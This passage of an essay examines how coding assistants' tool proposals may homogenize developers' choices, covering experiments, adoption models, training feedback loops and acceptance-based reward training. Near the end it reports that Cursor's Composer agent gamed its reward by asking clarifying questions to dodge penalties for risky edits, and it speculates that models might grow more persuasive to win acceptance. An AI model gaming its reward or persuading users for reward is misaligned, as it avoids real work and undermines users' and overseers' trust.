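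In the sepsis experiment, as in this example, each option on the menu gained less on average than a single proposal did. The AI's plans together gained about as much as the single recommendation, but in the example, the two databases on the menu together gain only half as much as PostgreSQL does alone. It is unknown whether the menu also kept physicians' choices more varied, because Sivaraman and colleagues report the number of different treatments chosen per patient only for physicians without advice, who chose an average of 7.7 out of 14 to 16. Buschek and colleagues found that suggestions replaced some of people's own phrases. In the birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common without suggestions, and parts of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them. But the researchers pooled the emails written with one, three and six suggestions,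 so this comparison doesn't show whether longer lists preserved more variety.

A better experiment would compare four groups of developers who need a database. One group would choose without help, one would see the agent's single pick, one would see three options the agent selected, and one would see three options drawn at random from all the workable databases. Shuffling the options would remove the advantage of being listed first. The random list would show how much of the effect comes from offering any short list, and the difference between the results for the two lists would show how much comes from the agent's selection.

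## What happens when many people accept the same model's proposals

Copies of one model have the same biases, so their suggestions push many projects in the same direction. Before coding agents existed, developers took advice about tools from colleagues, teachers and strangers on forums. Much of that advice was biased too, but in different ways. One colleague recommended PostgreSQL and another MongoDB, so across many projects their influence partly cancelled out.

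Suppose 1,000 projects each need a tool. Without any proposal, 40% would choose tool A, 35% tool B and 25% tool C. A model always proposes A, and 30% of developers accept regardless of what they wanted. A's share is then

$$0.30+0.70\times 0.40=0.58,$$

while B falls to 24.5% and C to 17.5%. The model has moved 180 projects to A.

Suppose each developer has a human adviser instead, and the advisers' favourites are also split 40/35/25. If 30% of developers again accept regardless, about 197 projects use a different tool from the one the developer would have chosen. That is slightly more than with the model, but the changes offset each other, so the overall shares stay at 40/35/25 on average.

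Real advisers are less independent than this, since they read the same blogs and follow the same fashions. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one adviser's lean towards A, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two advisers. The average lean of $N$ advisers has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right].$$

With 1,000 independent advisers, the average lean is typically about 3% as large as one adviser's. A correlation of 0.1 between advisers raises this to 32%, and for copies of one model ($\rho=1$) it is 100%. So human advice can also push a whole industry in one direction, though usually less strongly than advice from a single model.

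Some old sources of advice are disappearing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received 986 new questions in September 2026, down 99.1% from its 2022 level. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI isn't the only cause. In the same month, 16.46 million public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub credited an AI tool, and 87% of those credited Claude Code. Many uses of AI leave no credit line, so 87% isn't Claude Code's market share, but it suggests that a few tools could supply much of the advice developers now get.

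### Choosing for people and sorting their options

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared people's own choices with choices a model made for them. In one of their two studies, 348 people browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked at least ten items from each. Some saw the items in random order, and others saw them sorted by ChatGPT, either for people in general or for that person. The researchers then had GPT-5-mini pick the same number of items by itself.

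Sorting had almost no effect on the popularity or variety of people's picks across the three groups, apart from a small difference in popularity between the random and personalized orders.

The model's own picks differed much more. When it knew nothing about the person, it chose items 2.2 standard deviations more popular than people's own picks. With a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history, it chose items 0.74 standard deviations less popular than people's own picks, but the items it chose for each person were less varied on one of two measures. The picks also became more popular and less varied when the model chose one item at a time instead of all at once.

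Matz and colleagues call a choice distinctive if it is unpopular, even if other users make the same choice. An agent that recommended the same obscure film to everyone would score as highly distinctive, although everyone's choices would be identical. The study therefore shows that an agent with no information about its user favours popular items, but not how alike its users' choices become.

In the other study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that real users had followed, for 1,000 users. Both pages in each pair matched the user's taste, yet the model tended to choose the more popular one. Compared with picking at random, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations without personal information and 0.08 with it. These effects are small, but the study's design limited how large they could be.

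A proposal falls between a sorted catalogue and a choice an agent makes alone. The catalogue was a weak form of influence because it left all 150 items available and gave people nothing to accept with one keystroke. A coding agent that has already installed PostgreSQL is closer to the agents that chose alone, though the developer can still undo its choice. Matz and colleagues used only OpenAI's models and didn't test people who ask an assistant for a few suggestions and then decide.

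### Popular tools and new packages

A model can also favour popular tools by writing worse code for the others. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), named after the tendency of the rich to get richer, tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 79.8% of the puzzles on its first attempt in Python, but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, which are much less popular languages.

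Newer models have replaced these five, so the gaps may be smaller now. Popularity also didn't fully explain the gaps. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Rust (71.2%) than in C (67.8%), although C ranked third and Rust 13th in the popularity index that Gu and colleagues used.

Gu and colleagues also had coding assistants build applications with combinations of tools specified in the prompt. The experimenter wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the assistant. In one set of tasks, mainstream combinations typically worked after one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten. A developer can still ask for a niche tool, but the extra rounds make refusing the mainstream proposal more work. They may even change her baseline choice, if she expects the trouble and so never considers the niche tool.

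These experiments measure how well assistants perform, not which tools developers adopt. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated any effect of AI from the tools' existing popularity.

Malo and colleagues counted the new packages developers published in four public registries, including PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. They treated February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, as the start of the coding-agent period.

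| Average yearly growth in new packages | PyPI | crates.io |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before ChatGPT | 26% | 39% |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 1% | 19% |
| From February 2025 | 23% | 123% |

On crates.io, growth is now much faster than its average in any earlier period, but on PyPI it has only returned to roughly its old rate. Agents are a plausible cause, since they make packages easier to write. However, the best-fitting date for the change differs between registries, and Malo and colleagues note that spam, registry policies and changes in the number of developers could also explain some of the growth.

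Even if agents caused all the growth, it would measure how many packages people create, not which ones they use. Developers could publish twice as many database libraries while their agents kept installing the same one. New tools can still gain users, though. Malo and colleagues found that yearly installs of Bruno, an open-source alternative to the commercial tool Postman, rose from almost none to 54% of Postman's on Homebrew, a program for installing software. They don't know whether agents helped or hindered Bruno's rise.

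The evidence on code itself is mixed. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found that Python code became more similar in meaning in some comparisons between earlier periods and the period of coding agents, but not significantly more similar in syntax. It concludes that AI-assisted development doesn't necessarily make code more uniform. Even programs that look quite different can use the same database.

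In the pull requests that Twist and Zhang studied, the most commonly added Python package, `requests`, appeared in only 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added any. Reviewers also limited what agents could add, merging 57.4% of the pull requests with new dependencies compared with 72.5% of all pull requests, although the two groups contained different kinds of work.

To attribute a trend to AI proposals, researchers need to see adoption change when a model's preference changes. The shift in preference from Prisma to Drizzle between Claude models offers one opportunity to test this. If Drizzle's share of new projects jumped among teams using Opus 4.6 soon after its release, but not among similar teams that didn't use it, the model's proposals would be a likely cause. A general rise in Drizzle's downloads would be much weaker evidence, because the model may have switched for the same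 reasons developers did.

### When accepted code becomes training data

Models learn from code that developers have published, so some accepted proposals may become training data for later models. GitHub trained Copilot's completion model on nearly 10 million public and internal repositories. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers often mix AI-generated code with their own and don't always label it, which would make it hard for a company to keep that code out of its training data.

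This loop doesn't automatically make a popular tool more popular. If a model proposed each tool as often as it appeared in the training data, the 40/35/25 split would stay the same on average. In the example, A gains because the model proposes the most common tool every time. A then stays at 58%, however often the company retrains the model, as long as developers' own preferences don't change.

But the loop can make A's lead hard to overturn. Suppose B improves, so that 40% of developers now want B, 35% want A and 25% want C. Without a model, B would become the most common choice in new projects. If the model still proposes A and 30% of developers accept it regardless of what they want, A gets 54.5% of new projects and B only 28%. The next model is trained on those projects and proposes A again.

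If $a$ is again the share who accept regardless, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the shares who want A and B, then B overtakes A in new projects only if

$$(1-a)b_B>a+(1-a)b_A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad b_B-b_A>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With $a=0.3$, B needs a lead of about 43 percentage points in what developers want.

A's share can also keep growing if developers start to want whatever they see in existing projects. If their preferences in each round matched the previous round's shares, A would rise from 40% to 58%, 71%, 79% and then 86%. If they weighted existing projects and their original judgement equally, A would level off at about 68%.

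The calculation shows what could happen. Gu and colleagues describe a similar loop but didn't measure one. Companies also select their training data. GitHub, for example, removed duplicates and favoured modern code, which should weaken the advantage of older tools. Claude's move from Prisma to Drizzle shows that an established tool can lose its place from one model to the next.

### When acceptance becomes the reward

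A company can also train a model directly on whether users accept its suggestions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this in *When to Show a Suggestion?* Using records from 535 programmers who worked with Copilot, they trained a second model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and selected the version that the second model scored as most likely to be accepted.

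When the predictor had the problem description and at least the first line of the solution, it often chose a fragment. For more than 60 problems, its choice came from the first fifth of the solution. For at least 40, it chose only the first token (a word or part of a word).

Programmers would accept single lines more often than whole solutions because a short suggestion contains less that could be wrong, just as one choice is more likely to suit a developer than all twelve in a bundle. They would still usually prefer the whole solution.

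Mozannar and colleagues didn't show the fragments to programmers, and their predictor had learned only from suggestions that Copilot displayed. But GitHub later described the same risk in its own product. It addressed the risk with a new model, but an early version wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

To explain how Cursor trains its completion model on live acceptances, Jain gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

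$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size, which should make the model less likely to suggest fragments. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect users' reactions to it in about two hours.

This kind of training could turn a small difference in users' preferences into the same default for everyone. Suppose users accept only the tool they already want, and nothing in their code shows which one that is. With the 40/35/25 split, proposing A earns an average reward of 0.15, B earns 0.10, and C earns 0. A model that maximizes its reward will propose A every time, although 60% of users want something else. When a user's code does show which tool she wants, training on acceptance fits the proposal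 to her.

A model also gets the same reward whether a user accepts a proposal because she already wanted it or because it changed her mind. For a short completion, predicting what she is about to type is probably easier than persuading her, but for larger decisions, a model might get more reward by making its proposals more persuasive.

In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

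Whether an edit remains is a useful sign of its quality, but an edit can also remain because it is hard to remove. If a company rewarded an agent only for edits that remained, the agent would earn as much for a database the developer couldn't afford to replace as for one she liked.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell, and Cursor changed the reward to stop this. Clarifying questions can give users more control over a decision, but these partly served to avoid a penalty. Cursor says it still wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the reward has to preserve useful questions without encouraging the agent to avoid work.

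Other companies and researchers use different rewards. For its next edit suggestions, GitHub has a large reasoning model grade the edits, so the preferences in training come from the grader and its instructions rather than directly from users. Acceptance still affects which version users get, because GitHub compares candidates in live tests before it releases one. Published research on code completion mostly uses similarity to existing code as the reward, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). But training on live acceptance may spread. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains a model on acceptances and rejections and releases the new version if its acceptance rate is higher.

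### The case for shared defaults

A thousand projects can be better off using the same tool than each using its favourite. Developers can move between the projects without learning a new tool and reuse each other's code. A library with many users also tends to get more bug reports and fixes. The libraries in Latendresse and colleagues' study were well established as measured by forks (copies that other developers had made on GitHub), with a median of roughly 1,300 to 1,700, depending on the model.

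Shared defaults can spread good habits too. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, which makes later updates less likely to break the program. They cite earlier research in which chat models mentioned versions in only about 9% of discussions about libraries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer who had never thought about versions would benefit from an agent that specified them by default.

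An open-source project doesn't always get more support when more people use it. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Koren and others (2026), which predicts that when people use open-source code through AI, its maintainers may receive less of the feedback and other benefits that keep them working on it. When an agent installs a library for a developer, she may have little reason to read the library's website or report a bug.

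Competition between models can also limit the effect. Suppose half of the 1,000 projects use a model that proposes A and half use one that proposes C. A's share then rises from 40% to 43%, rather than to 58%, and C's rises from 25% to 32.5%. But B's share still falls to 24.5%, just as it did when every model proposed A. Competition preserves variety only if the models' preferences differ, and the models that Twist and colleagues tested tended to favour similar libraries.

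Perhaps the best argument for shared defaults is that a company can correct a bad one for everybody at once. GitHub trained its completion model to prefer current APIs over outdated ones, and users got the change with the new release. Nobody could correct a thousand human advisers so quickly. But a bad change would spread just as fast, and a new release doesn't repair projects whose developers have already accepted the old default.

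Correction also depends on somebody noticing a problem. An outdated interface eventually causes errors, so GitHub has a clear reason to stop proposing it. If A works well, GitHub has no such reason to stop proposing it, even though 105 of the 1,000 projects would otherwise have used B and 75 would have used C.
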